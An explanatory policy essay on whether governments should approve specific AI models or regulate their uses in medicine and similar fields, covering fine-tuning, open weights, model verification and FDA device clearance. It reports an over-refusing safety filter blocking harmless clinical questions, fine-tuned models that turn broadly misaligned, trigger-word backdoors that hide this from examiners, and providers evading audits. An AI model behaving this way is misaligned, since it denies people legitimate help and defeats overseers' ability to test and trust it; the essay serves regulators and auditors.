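# Approving Particular AI Models or Regulating Their Uses in High-Stakes Fields

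## Two ways to regulate AI in a high-stakes field

Governments can regulate artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, elections, national security and similar fields by setting rules for the technology or for the conduct of the people who use it. For example, a health ministry worried about AI systems advising clinicians on drug doses can publish a list of the models that clinics may use for this purpose and forbid the rest. It can also let each clinic choose its own tools and hold the clinic responsible for its dosing advice, whether the dose came from a chatbot, a printed table or a pharmacist's memory.

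The ministry's list is a whitelist, which names models, products or software builds and bars people from using anything else for the given purpose. The clinic's duty is an example of a use rule, a legal rule about what a person or firm does, whatever tool they use. Use rules can apply before anyone is hurt. A ministry may fine a clinic after an overdose, but it may also require a pharmacist to sign off every dose in advance. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), many regimes called use regulation are in practice preventive.

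A whitelist usually rests on approval regulation. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines this as required minimum testing of a product combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on that testing. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs this way. A ministry could also compile a whitelist without any testing, for example by selecting products by country of origin.

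### Models, systems and the people who handle them

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of connected processing units. Each connection has a strength, a number called a weight, and training consists largely of adjusting the weights when the model makes mistakes. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and suitable computers can run the model. Developers build a general-purpose model for many tasks rather than one field, so the same model, with the same weights, may draft a letter and suggest a dose of warfarin. Developing a leading general-purpose model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts.

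Some developers keep their models' weights private and sell access over the internet, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the strongest private ones. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them, and people can run them where nobody is monitoring.

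Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. For example, a hospital group might fine-tune a general-purpose model on a large collection of radiological images. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Fine-tuning can also remove the original developer's safeguards, sometimes by accident.

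Clinics, however, use AI systems, which consist of one or more models and the software around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Lawmakers have found the boundary between model and system hard to draw. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that existing definitions were ambiguous and inconsistent about this boundary. They propose a narrow test for present-day neural networks. The model is the trained parameters and the computational specification needed to run them, and everything else belongs to the system. Their test sorts the parts of an imaginary dosing assistant as follows.

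| Part of the dosing assistant | What it is | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | Yes |
| Fine-tuning adapter | A set of extra trained numbers that someone attaches to the original weights | Yes |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as an order to round doses down for frail patients | No |
| Reference database | The drug formulary that the system searches before it answers | No |
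| Temperature | A setting that affects how the system picks each next word | No |
| Input and output filters | Software that blocks or edits questions and answers | Sometimes, if the filter itself contains trained numbers |

Every part in the "no" rows can alter the dose that a patient receives. Sun and colleagues observe that a model may pass rigorous safety assessments while the system built around it still behaves in ways that do not match the model's intended performance. Courts have begun to consider this distinction too. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. It blamed them rather than the underlying model because parts of the app outside the model had elicited the obscene output.

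Several parties are involved in getting an AI model from training to the patient. The developer trains the model and decides how to release it. A hosting site such as Hugging Face distributes open weights. A downstream modifier is anyone who alters a model that someone else trained, such as a university hospital, a start-up or a hobbyist. A product builder connects the model to data and tools and sells the result. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the AI system, which is the clinic in the dosing example. One party can hold several of these roles. A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model for its own wards, for example, is a modifier, builder and deployer.

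Many people and organisations modify existing AI models. Williams and colleagues report that by early 2025 Hugging Face hosted over 900,000 models, many of them apparently altered versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify OpenAI's models, grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Many products also now combine several models and services, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) argue in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for a Brussels think tank with support from Amazon and Microsoft among others. They argue that such products already fit poorly into the EU AI Act's chain of model provider, system provider and deployer.

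### What an approval covers

Few real regimes are pure whitelists or pure use rules, partly because the unit of approval, meaning the thing an approval covers, varies widely. If the ministry approves a set of weights, it fixes the learned numbers but leaves the prompt, the formulary and the filters to whoever builds the product. Approval of a finished product, the US approach to medical devices, covers those other parts as well and normally holds only for a stated use. Certification of US voting machines goes further and covers an exact software build, so the certificate no longer applies after even a small correction to the code. China instead registers generative AI services.

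Governments can also approve people and organisations. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers as firms, identified by a measure such as yearly spending on AI research, much as US law already supervises insurers and financial companies. They argue this partly because a rule that looks only at a model's properties misses some of the risk. A powerful system may now combine several models with other software, and its abilities depend on that software and on the computing power used for each answer. Export controls can instead specify who may receive a model.

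A licence for a firm is close to a use rule, because the firm keeps it by conducting itself properly and may change its models many times while holding it. Approvals for a stated use also overlap with use rules. If a clinic uses an approved dosing product to diagnose depression, the approval does not cover that use, even though the clinic is allowed to own the product.

Road traffic shows how the two kinds of rule can work together while staying separate. Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, makes the comparison in his 2026 essay *Responsibility follows control*. US manufacturers certify that their cars meet federal safety standards, drivers must pass a test, states set blood-alcohol limits, and bars need licences that they can lose. Each rule applies to whoever controls one decision. Buytaert once wanted something like drug approval for software, but gave up the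 idea because regulators approve a drug for one or a few intended uses, while people use a general-purpose model for a great many.

### The basic case for each

One argument for whitelists is that a test before release can catch a fault before anyone takes the wrong dose, whereas a lawsuit can only compensate the family afterward. An equally important argument is that a rural clinic with four staff lacks the expertise to evaluate a neural network, and it would be wasteful for ten thousand clinics to try when one well-equipped laboratory could do it for all of them. Rules on use that are enforced after the event may also fail to reach the model's developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. The police would have to pursue each case, possibly with no consequences for the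 developer. Regulators also need to know how a model will be used before they can write rules for those uses. One witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that nobody can count the applications of a general-purpose model and that trying to regulate its extreme risks use by use is a "losing game of whac-a-mole", but accepted application-level rules for other risks.

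Supporters of use rules answer that harm depends on context. The statement that an adult may take up to four grams of paracetamol a day is routine for a pharmacist but dangerous for a heavy drinker with a damaged liver, and nothing in the model's weights distinguishes the two readers. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argued that a model's creator, like the maker of a web browser or a calculator, cannot prevent every harmful use, and that lawmakers should therefore regulate high-risk applications such as healthcare. Use rules also last longer. When a clinic replaces its model, its duty to give safe advice doesn't change, whereas a whitelist of approved models needs a new entry, probably after months of testing. Lawyers call the underlying principle technological neutrality. Meyers and colleagues extend it to the supply chain, arguing that the law should not favour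 one way of dividing work among firms over another unless a higher goal, such as accountability, justifies it.

Both arguments have weaknesses. A whitelist relies on tests, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Carpenter and Ezell also see several reasons to think that approval regulation, applied simplistically, would suit the most advanced AI models badly. Use rules are more burdensome than some of their supporters think. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that they can burden developers as well, because the cost of compliance discourages customers from adopting AI.

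Much of the disagreement is about whether the danger comes from the model or from how people use it. If a model miscalculates children's doses wherever it is used, one check of the model itself will do more than any number of inspections of the places that use it. If it answers well only when clinicians enter the patient's kidney function, testing the model will not help much, but a rule requiring them to enter it might. Dosing advice probably involves both kinds of fault, so it is worth examining how particular regimes work as well as the principle behind them.

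### Five questions to put to any regime

Five questions make it possible to compare regimes as different as medical-device clearance and export controls. The dosing example shows what each question involves.

1. **What is the unit of approval, or the forbidden act?** A list with only a brand name on it settles very little, because companies often sell a bundle of weights, filters and instructions under the name of "model". Sun and colleagues point to the "model card", or public documentation, of Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which describes safety filtering at the level of the product. A use rule needs equal care. "Unsafe dosing advice" is hard to enforce, while "a dose that no pharmacist has checked" gives an inspector something to look for.

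2. **How does anyone check compliance?** An inspector who has the clinic's copy of the weights can compare it with the approved file. If the clinic reaches the model over the internet, the provider typically decides when to update it, and neither clinic nor inspector may notice that the approved version has gone. Under a use rule the inspector examines records, staff and patients' outcomes, and so depends heavily on what the clinic chose to write down.

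3. **Which changes void an approval?** If every change does, the ministry must reapprove the assistant each time the formulary gains a drug. If none does, the approval soon covers a system that nobody has tested. Regulators and campaigners have proposed various lines in between. ControlAI, a campaign group, would license applications that developers build on approved models, with automatic approval where the application adds no significant capability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for general-purpose models takes a quantitative approach: someone who modifies such a model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, meaning the amount of calculation. Set beside the figure of less than 1% for typical fine-tuning costs, that line leaves most modifiers well below it. A pure use rule avoids the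 problem, since no approval exists to lapse.

4. **Who falls outside the rule?** The ministry's list binds clinics. It does not bind a patient who downloads an open-weight model and asks it about insulin, or a foreign website that offers the same advice. A duty on licensed clinicians has the same gap unless the legislature words it to cover anyone who gives dosing advice.

5. **Who answers for harm?** A clinic that used an approved product will point to the approval, the builder will point to the modifier, and the modifier may know little about how the developer trained the original. The developer, as Williams and colleagues note, is unlikely to foresee every alteration that others will make. Buytaert's answer is that each party should answer for the decisions it controlled: developers for testing and release, builders for what the system may access and do, users for deliberate misuse. That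 is easiest to apply when each decision has one identifiable owner, and open weights spread the decisions among people who may never have dealt with one another.

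## What fine-tuning and open weights do to a tested model

When the health ministry tests the dosing assistant, the result applies to one configuration: a set of weights stored at a particular numerical precision, with a particular system prompt, set of tools and edition of the drug formulary. Most of these can change while the weights stay the same.

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, rank the usual ways of customising a model by depth. The shallowest are writing a different prompt, adjusting a setting such as the temperature, and connecting the model to an organisation's own documents (retrieval-augmented generation). Fine-tuning goes deeper because it changes the model's trained weights or adds new ones. Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is the deepest. Shallow changes can still be dangerous. In one of their hypothetical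 cases, a maintenance assistant puts workers at risk by relying on an outdated manual, even though the model itself is unchanged.

Filters can have a large effect too. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, compiled 1,100 risky medical questions, on subjects such as poisoning and overdose, and used another AI model to judge the answers. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 1.6% of them unsafely. Adding the filter Llama-Guard-3-1B, without changing the model's weights, cut the rate to 0.1%. But the score for safe and useful guidance also fell, from 96.2 to 1.3 out of 100, because the filter mostly just blocked the questions. It also blocked 7.4% of a set of harmless clinical questions.

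Hacker and Holweg therefore want two rounds of testing. The original developer would test the base model in a general setting, and whoever customises it would test the result in the setting where people will use it. If someone keeps an untouched copy of the base model, an investigator can give both versions the same question to see whether the changes caused a fault, which would help the ministry assign blame. But this approach also leaves the second round to organisations like the rural clinic with four staff, even though whitelists are supposed to avoid that.

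### Safety lost through harmless training

Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but fine-tuning it afterwards can weaken this behavior even if the new data contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* When they fine-tuned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers, the models became less safe, according to *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026). As few as ten deliberately harmful training examples were enough to defeat the safeguards, according to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026). Other researchers later undid a model's safety training for less than $200.

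Researchers still dispute why this happens. One explanation is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, so further training easily disturbs it. Another is that refusal depends on a small part of the weights, which training on almost any broad task will overwrite. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this second account but notes that other researchers have found no clean separation between the changes that make a model safer and those that make it more capable.

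Seth and colleagues, who work mainly at the company Lexsi Labs, also point out that the loss arises in the fine-tuned copy, so whoever did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure and repair it. In the dosing example, that could be a hospital or a small supplier, which could miss a fall in refusals if it checked only whether the model still answered medical questions correctly. Lexsi Labs publishes software for detecting and repairing such losses, so it has some interest in the problem, but other groups have also measured them in medical models.

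*JMedEthicBench* (2026), which tests medical safety through multi-turn conversations in Japanese, compared two general models with medical versions that another developer had fine-tuned from them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the pair with 8 billion parameters (roughly the number of weights) in each model, and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the pair with 32 billion. Because the models in each pair are the same size and one was fine-tuned from the other, the medical training is the likely cause.

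Li and colleagues report a much larger gap, which is harder to interpret. They found that 1.6% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers were unsafe, compared with 61.2% for UltraMedical, a related medical model. They treat this as the clearest example of fine-tuning making a model less safe, but that assumes UltraMedical's developers started from the Instruct model. If they started from the raw Llama model, before Meta's safety training, it would have had much less safety to lose. Another medical version, whose name indicates that its developer did start from the Instruct model, gave only 4.8% unsafe answers.

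Results also depend on the test. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) measured safety in models that direct a care robot. UltraMedical was consistently safer than its general counterpart in that test, while Aloe, another medical model, was less safe than its general counterpart. But on Li and colleagues' questions, a Llama-based version of Aloe gave unsafe answers 23.9% of the time, far less often than UltraMedical. A ministry approving medical models would probably have made different choices depending on which of these tests it used.

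Some of the damage may simply come from unsafe answers in the medical training data. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) screened existing medical training sets and found answers that conflict with patient safety. It proposes selecting training examples for their effect on safety as well as on medical skill. This is sensible, but it assumes that harmful data can be recognised by their effects on the chosen safety tests.

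### Narrow training with broad effects

The losses described so far mostly involve models refusing less. In early 2025 researchers reported a different effect, which they called emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task changed a model's behavior on unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 artificial coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. When the researchers asked it ordinary questions unrelated to code, its answers sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, or violent or illegal advice. Across a selected set of questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from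 the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

Betley and colleagues ran three comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect. Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it comply but did not make it malicious in general. The same insecure code did little harm when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. They suggest that the model picks up the apparent intent behind the examples as well as their content. Other groups have since produced the effect with different data, including bad medical advice. Models trained on that advice, or on risky financial or sporting advice, gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

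For a regulator, some of the smaller findings may matter more than the main one. The researchers could produce models that misbehaved only when a particular word appeared in the question, so an examiner who did not know the word would see a normal model. Misaligned answers also became more common when the researchers asked for answers formatted as computer code, even from models that had seemed unaffected. A ministry's test could therefore miss the problem because its questions did not look like the training data.

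These results are limited because the main evaluation used eight selected questions and most of the training sets were at least partly artificial. Fine-tuning on a hospital's own correct records is also quite different from training on hidden sabotage. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a change is safe because it is narrow.

An inspector also cannot rely on reading the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made a GPT-4.1 model misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned, even though an inspector would have seen only numbers in the file.

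### When is a copy the same model?

If altering a model can invalidate its test results, the ministry needs to know whether the clinic is running the version the ministry approved. The obvious way to check is to use a hash, a short code computed from a file, which in practice changes if any bit of the file changes. The ministry publishes the hash of the approved weights, and an inspector computes the hash of the clinic's copy and compares the two.

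Suppose the approved model has 70 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), which makes the file about 140 gigabytes. Many clinics could not afford the hardware to run it, so a supplier compresses the model by rounding each weight to one of 16 possible values, which needs only 4 bits. This is called quantisation, and it shrinks the file to about 35 gigabytes, plus a little extra for scaling factors. Nearly every byte of the file is different, so it fails the hash check, though the model may give almost the same advice as before.

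How closely a compressed copy matches the original model depends on how much it is compressed. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, trained software to tell the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 training examples for each version. The software was right about half the time, no better than guessing, although similar software had reached about 98% when telling unrelated models apart. Compression to 4 bits is riskier. On some coding tasks, a 4-bit copy of one small Llama model produced nonsense. The ministry could not safely exempt every compressed copy, so it would have to test each one or decide how much compression to allow.

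The opposite error, passing a system that has changed, is at least as serious. If the clinic keeps the original 140-gigabyte file but adds the instruction "give one dose and leave out the warnings", the file still passes. It also passes if the clinic connects a web search tool or attaches a fine-tuning adapter from a separate file. The ministry could also require hashes of the prompt, the adapter and the formulary, much as a voting machine's certificate covers the whole software build, but then each monthly update of the formulary would void the approval.

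A matching hash is good evidence that nobody has tampered with a file. It is less reliable as evidence of behaviour, because a model can behave differently with the same hash, or the same way with a new one. Checking the hash also requires access to the file.

### Identifying a model from its answers

A clinic that uses a model over the internet has no weights file to show an inspector, who can only send questions and study the replies. These vary from one run to the next because the model chooses words partly at random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats this as a standard statistical problem. The inspector collects one batch of answers from the provider's endpoint (the address at which it serves the model) and another from a trusted copy of the weights, then tests whether both could have come from the same source.

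Their preferred test lines up two answers to the same question and counts the positions at which they have the same token, or word fragment. Leaving aside a scaling factor, it combines three averages:

*distance = average match within the trusted batch + average match within the endpoint's batch − 2 × average match between the batches*

Suppose answers within each batch match at 20 of 50 positions on average. If answers from different batches also match at 20 positions, the distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 20), or zero. If they match at only 14, the distance is 12. To see whether chance could explain that, the inspector can mix the answers together, split them at random into two new batches and recompute the distance, repeating this many times. If very few of the random splits give a distance of 12 or more, the endpoint is probably serving something other than the trusted model.

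In simulations with about ten answers per question, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as compression. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were code and the test questions came from Wikipedia.

Gao and colleagues then ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints where nine companies were offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed; Liang co-founded that company, as the paper discloses. A failure does not prove cheating or poor quality, since a provider may have compressed the model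 or got a setting wrong. At the time, only two of the companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

Cai and colleagues describe how a provider can make cheating much harder to detect, by sending only some questions to a cheaper model or by recognising well-known test questions and saving the genuine model for those. Even without such tricks, the test caught 8-bit compression less than 20% of the time when they applied it to a smaller model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a method intended to improve detection and tries it on compression, fine-tuning and outright replacement of the model.

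In fingerprinting, an inspector sends a model carefully chosen prompts and compares the replies with a library of known models to find the closest match. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used it on unofficial resellers, which offer access to leading models at a discount or in countries that the official services do not cover. They found 17 such resellers in use across 187 academic papers and audited three of them in depth. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed the fingerprint check. Some endpoints sold as GPT-5 looked more like a small open-weight Chinese model.

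A fingerprint check can miss a large drop in accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical licensing questions when the researchers used Google's own service, but about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprinting tool still identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although one was an unusually distant match. The cause is unknown, but a clinic that knew only the model's name could have predicted little about the answers it would get.

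Zhang and colleagues also measured both methods' error rates on endpoints they had set up themselves. Fingerprinting missed 5% of the substitutes and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest endpoints. Model equality testing missed 18.67% and wrongly flagged 4.67%. These error rates make a failed check a good reason to investigate but a weak basis for a fine.

The ministry could instead repeat its own medical test on the live service. In the Gemini case, this would have exposed the problem at once, whatever the cause. Re-testing measures what the ministry cares about most, but only for the questions asked and on the day of the test. It would work best with unpublished questions, sent at unpredictable times through an ordinary clinic's account, so the provider could not tell the inspector from a customer.

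### Attestation and mathematical proof

Attestation checks a model using hardware instead of the model's answers. Some processors have an isolated region, called a trusted execution environment, that even the computer's operating system cannot read. The processor measures the software loaded there and signs a report of the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. An inspector elsewhere can check the signature and compare the measurement with the approved one.

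Researchers have extended the idea to the parts of a system that a hash of the weights does not cover. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a signed record that ties together the weights, the system prompt, the input and the output. *Attestable Audit* (2026) links a hash of the loaded weights to the model's benchmark scores, so a customer can confirm, without seeing the weights, that the model now running is the one that was tested. For models that run on a user's own device, *AttestLLM* (2025) uses the device's secure hardware to check randomly chosen layers at intervals.

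Even a perfect attestation proves only which software ran, so somebody still has to show that its advice is safe. The inspector must also trust the chip maker and, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out, needs an up-to-date list of approved measurements to compare against. The larger obstacle at present is availability. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none offered attestation to customers using models through their standard interfaces. Ansari attributes this to the companies' product decisions and thinks they could comply with a legal requirement within two or three years.

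Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) lists what a provider can now change without the customer noticing: the model, its precision, the hidden system prompt, how much of the conversation the model reads and how long it reasons. A full proof would show that the provider carried out the right computation, without revealing the weights. However, the most efficient earlier system Song knows of takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to initially process the prompt, and it proves a simplified version of the model instead of the one that runs.

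Song's own system checks random samples of the real computation, which takes less computing but is less strict. At the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation on every answer and still pass. Stricter settings require more computing. One proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds of processing, and the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above is more than a hundred times larger.

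All of these schemes need the cooperation of whoever runs the machine. A regulator can require a hospital or a cloud company to cooperate, but a patient who downloads an open-weight model to a laptop has no reason to attest to anything. The patient will also often choose a version that somebody has already altered.

### Counting the copies and trying to protect them

*Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 models on Hugging Face that their uploaders had labelled as derivatives of just four small base models, from the Llama, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen families. All four have fewer than 2 billion parameters, so the count excludes derivatives of larger, more capable open-weight models. It also excludes unlabelled and private copies. Asking each of the 2,700 models Li and colleagues' 1,100 questions would produce almost three million answers. Software could grade that many, but a panel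 of doctors could not, and more derivatives would appear in the meantime.

An alternative is to make open weights harder to alter. Some developers try to train models to resist harmful fine-tuning. Others use "unlearning", further training intended to remove dangerous knowledge. Seth and colleagues warn that unlearning may suppress knowledge without erasing it, since other researchers have recovered supposedly unlearned abilities with light fine-tuning. They add that lasting safeguards are hard to certify. This matters to a regulator because an untried attack may still succeed.

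Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start is more promising. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text relevant to biological weapons from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or through a search tool. The method also requires training a new model, so it cannot help with weights that are already public.

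Filtering suits knowledge that few legitimate users need. It is much less useful for the dosing assistant, because a model that has never learned which doses are lethal cannot warn a pharmacist about them. Safety in medicine depends largely on how the model uses what it knows, which is what fine-tuning changes most easily. Ansari similarly concludes that, for enforcement in general, fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, while controls in the platform around it can survive. A hospital can keep its filters, its logs and its pharmacist's signature whichever weights it runs, but somebody who downloads the weights does not receive those controls with them.

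## US medical devices: clearance of a finished product for a stated use

FDA regulates drugs and medical devices, and some software counts as a device. FDA reviews each device as a finished product, including any prompts, filters, screens and instructions that the maker sells with an AI model, and does not keep a list of approved models. By September 2026 it had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive.

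### Intended use and the 510(k) route

Whether software counts as a device depends largely on its intended use, the purpose for which its maker offers it. US law defines a device partly as a product intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. FDA infers this use mainly from labels, advertising and what the maker tells customers. A program that multiplies numbers is not a device, but it becomes one if its maker sells it to calculate insulin doses. Two companies could therefore sell products containing identical model weights, and only one of them would need FDA's permission.

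The law sorts devices into three classes, from low risk (class I) to high risk (class III). Most class III devices need premarket approval, which usually requires clinical evidence. Makers of moderate-risk devices mostly use an easier route, named after section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. Roughly, the two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not make the new device less safe or effective or raise different kinds of safety questions. If FDA agrees, it "clears" the device. A maker that cannot find a suitable predicate can ask FDA to create a new category through the De Novo route.

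More than 96% of AI-enabled devices reach the market through 510(k), according to an American Hospital Association figure in 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Makers who use this route don't have to prove again what an earlier maker has already proved. But a new device may resemble its predicate in the ways FDA compares and differ in some other way that matters.

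### UpDoc: conversation around an insulin calculator

UpDoc, an app from a Californian company of the same name, tells adults with type 2 diabetes how much insulin to take. Patients report their blood glucose, meals, symptoms and insulin use by typing, chatting or speaking. FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the company announced the clearance six months later and described UpDoc as the first software device with patient-facing large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

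A language model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, which would be dangerous in software that sets insulin doses. UpDoc uses a language model only to talk to the patient, and a separate part of the software calculates the doses. A doctor first enters a treatment plan with the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose, and the software calculates each dose from this plan. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* describes the dosing part as a locked, deterministic algorithm, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

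The predicate was d-Nav, an insulin calculator from Hygieia. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* treats the two products as having the same intended use, users and settings. Both belong to a product category for drug dose calculators, although that category falls under a regulation about predicting lung function. The company's own summary, which FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes the differences in more detail.

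| Feature | d-Nav (the predicate) | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data | Keypad or linked glucose meter | Keypad, linked device, chat or voice |
| Insulin products supported | 11 | 14 |
| How often the dose may rise | At most once a week | Every 3 to 10 days, as the doctor decides |
| Usual limit on one change | 20%, or just under 30% for increases in some plans | 20%, unless the doctor sets another limit |
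| Symptoms | Not recorded | Recorded, and able to change the dose or lock the app |

UpDoc did no clinical testing, and FDA's decision summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The summary does describe studies that tested whether patients and clinicians could carry out the critical tasks safely. The company also supplied documentation of its software tests, risk analysis and cybersecurity, to the standard for software with a "major" level of concern. Relying on this evidence seems reasonable for the dosing arithmetic, since a doctor sets the rules and a similar calculator was already on sale. It is harder to judge whether the evidence is enough for the conversation, which is new.

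The decision summary refers only to a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language model. The company's summary lists "conversational data collection" among the differences from d-Nav. But the conversation can affect the dose. Suppose a patient says that her reading is "one fifteen" and the app records 150. The algorithm will then calculate the wrong dose even if it works as designed. If a patient says he feels "a bit wobbly", the software has to determine whether that is a symptom of low blood sugar.

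The design offers some protection against such errors. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, and by default no single adjustment can exceed 20%. FDA's reviewers may also have examined the language model in unpublished documents. But the public documents give no error rate for the conversation, so a hospital considering UpDoc cannot learn from them how often it mishears a number.

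The silence about the model may also explain an apparent contradiction. Months after UpDoc announced its clearance, a spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Both statements could be true if FDA regards UpDoc as a dose calculator with a chat interface. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the cleared product in much the same way, as a deterministic protocol with a conversational interface.

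### Which changes need a new clearance

Once FDA has cleared a device, the maker must file a new 510(k) before making a major change to the device's intended use or any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The maker initially decides whether a change requires a new filing, and must document that decision. If the maker fails to file when required, the device becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and selling it is unlawful.

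Filing again for every significant update would be slow for software, so the law also allows a predetermined change control plan. The maker lists the changes it expects to make and the tests that each must pass. FDA reviews this plan along with the device, and the maker can later make the listed changes without a new filing. FDA's decision summary says that UpDoc's plan has six categories of change but lists only five, and the company's summary also gives five:

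1. **Default values and clinical definitions.** UpDoc may change the number of readings that it averages, the maximum dose that a doctor can configure, or the definition of a symptom.
2. **Insulin products.** It may add newly approved insulins and update dosing ranges to match clinical guidelines.
3. **Dosing features.** It may add support for carbohydrate counting and for sliding scales, which tie the dose to the current glucose reading.
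4. **The interface.** It may change layouts and add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin.
5. **Ways of entering data.** It may accept existing kinds of data from new sources, such as Apple HealthKit or a different glucose monitor.

Every change must pass all automated tests, keep the dosing logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decisions unchanged. Data from a new source must match manually entered values exactly.

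Replacing or fine-tuning the language model is not on the list. UpDoc would not necessarily need a new clearance for either change. The company says it will evaluate any change outside the plan to determine whether it must file. It could argue that a newer model cannot affect safety much because the model never calculates a dose. A sceptical reviewer could point to the misheard glucose reading. Either way, the company first decides for itself whether replacing the model requires a filing, and the model is probably the component it is most likely to replace, given how often developers release new ones.

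Under the plan, UpDoc can raise the maximum configurable insulin dose but has no advance permission to change its chat software. The likely reason is that engineers can specify exactly what a new dose limit should do and check that it does so every time, but they cannot list every correct reply in an open-ended conversation. The new languages are a harder case. FDA's summary classes them as interface changes, which makes sense for buttons and printed instructions, but a language model that understands English speakers well may misunderstand Mandarin speakers more often.

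### Aidoc: one model for many findings

In January 2026, the FDA cleared an Aidoc product in which one foundation model is used to check CT scans for many findings. A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Medical AI used to be much narrower. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* gives the example of a model that could detect a collapsed lung on a chest scan but could not detect a broken rib unless its developers retrained it from scratch.

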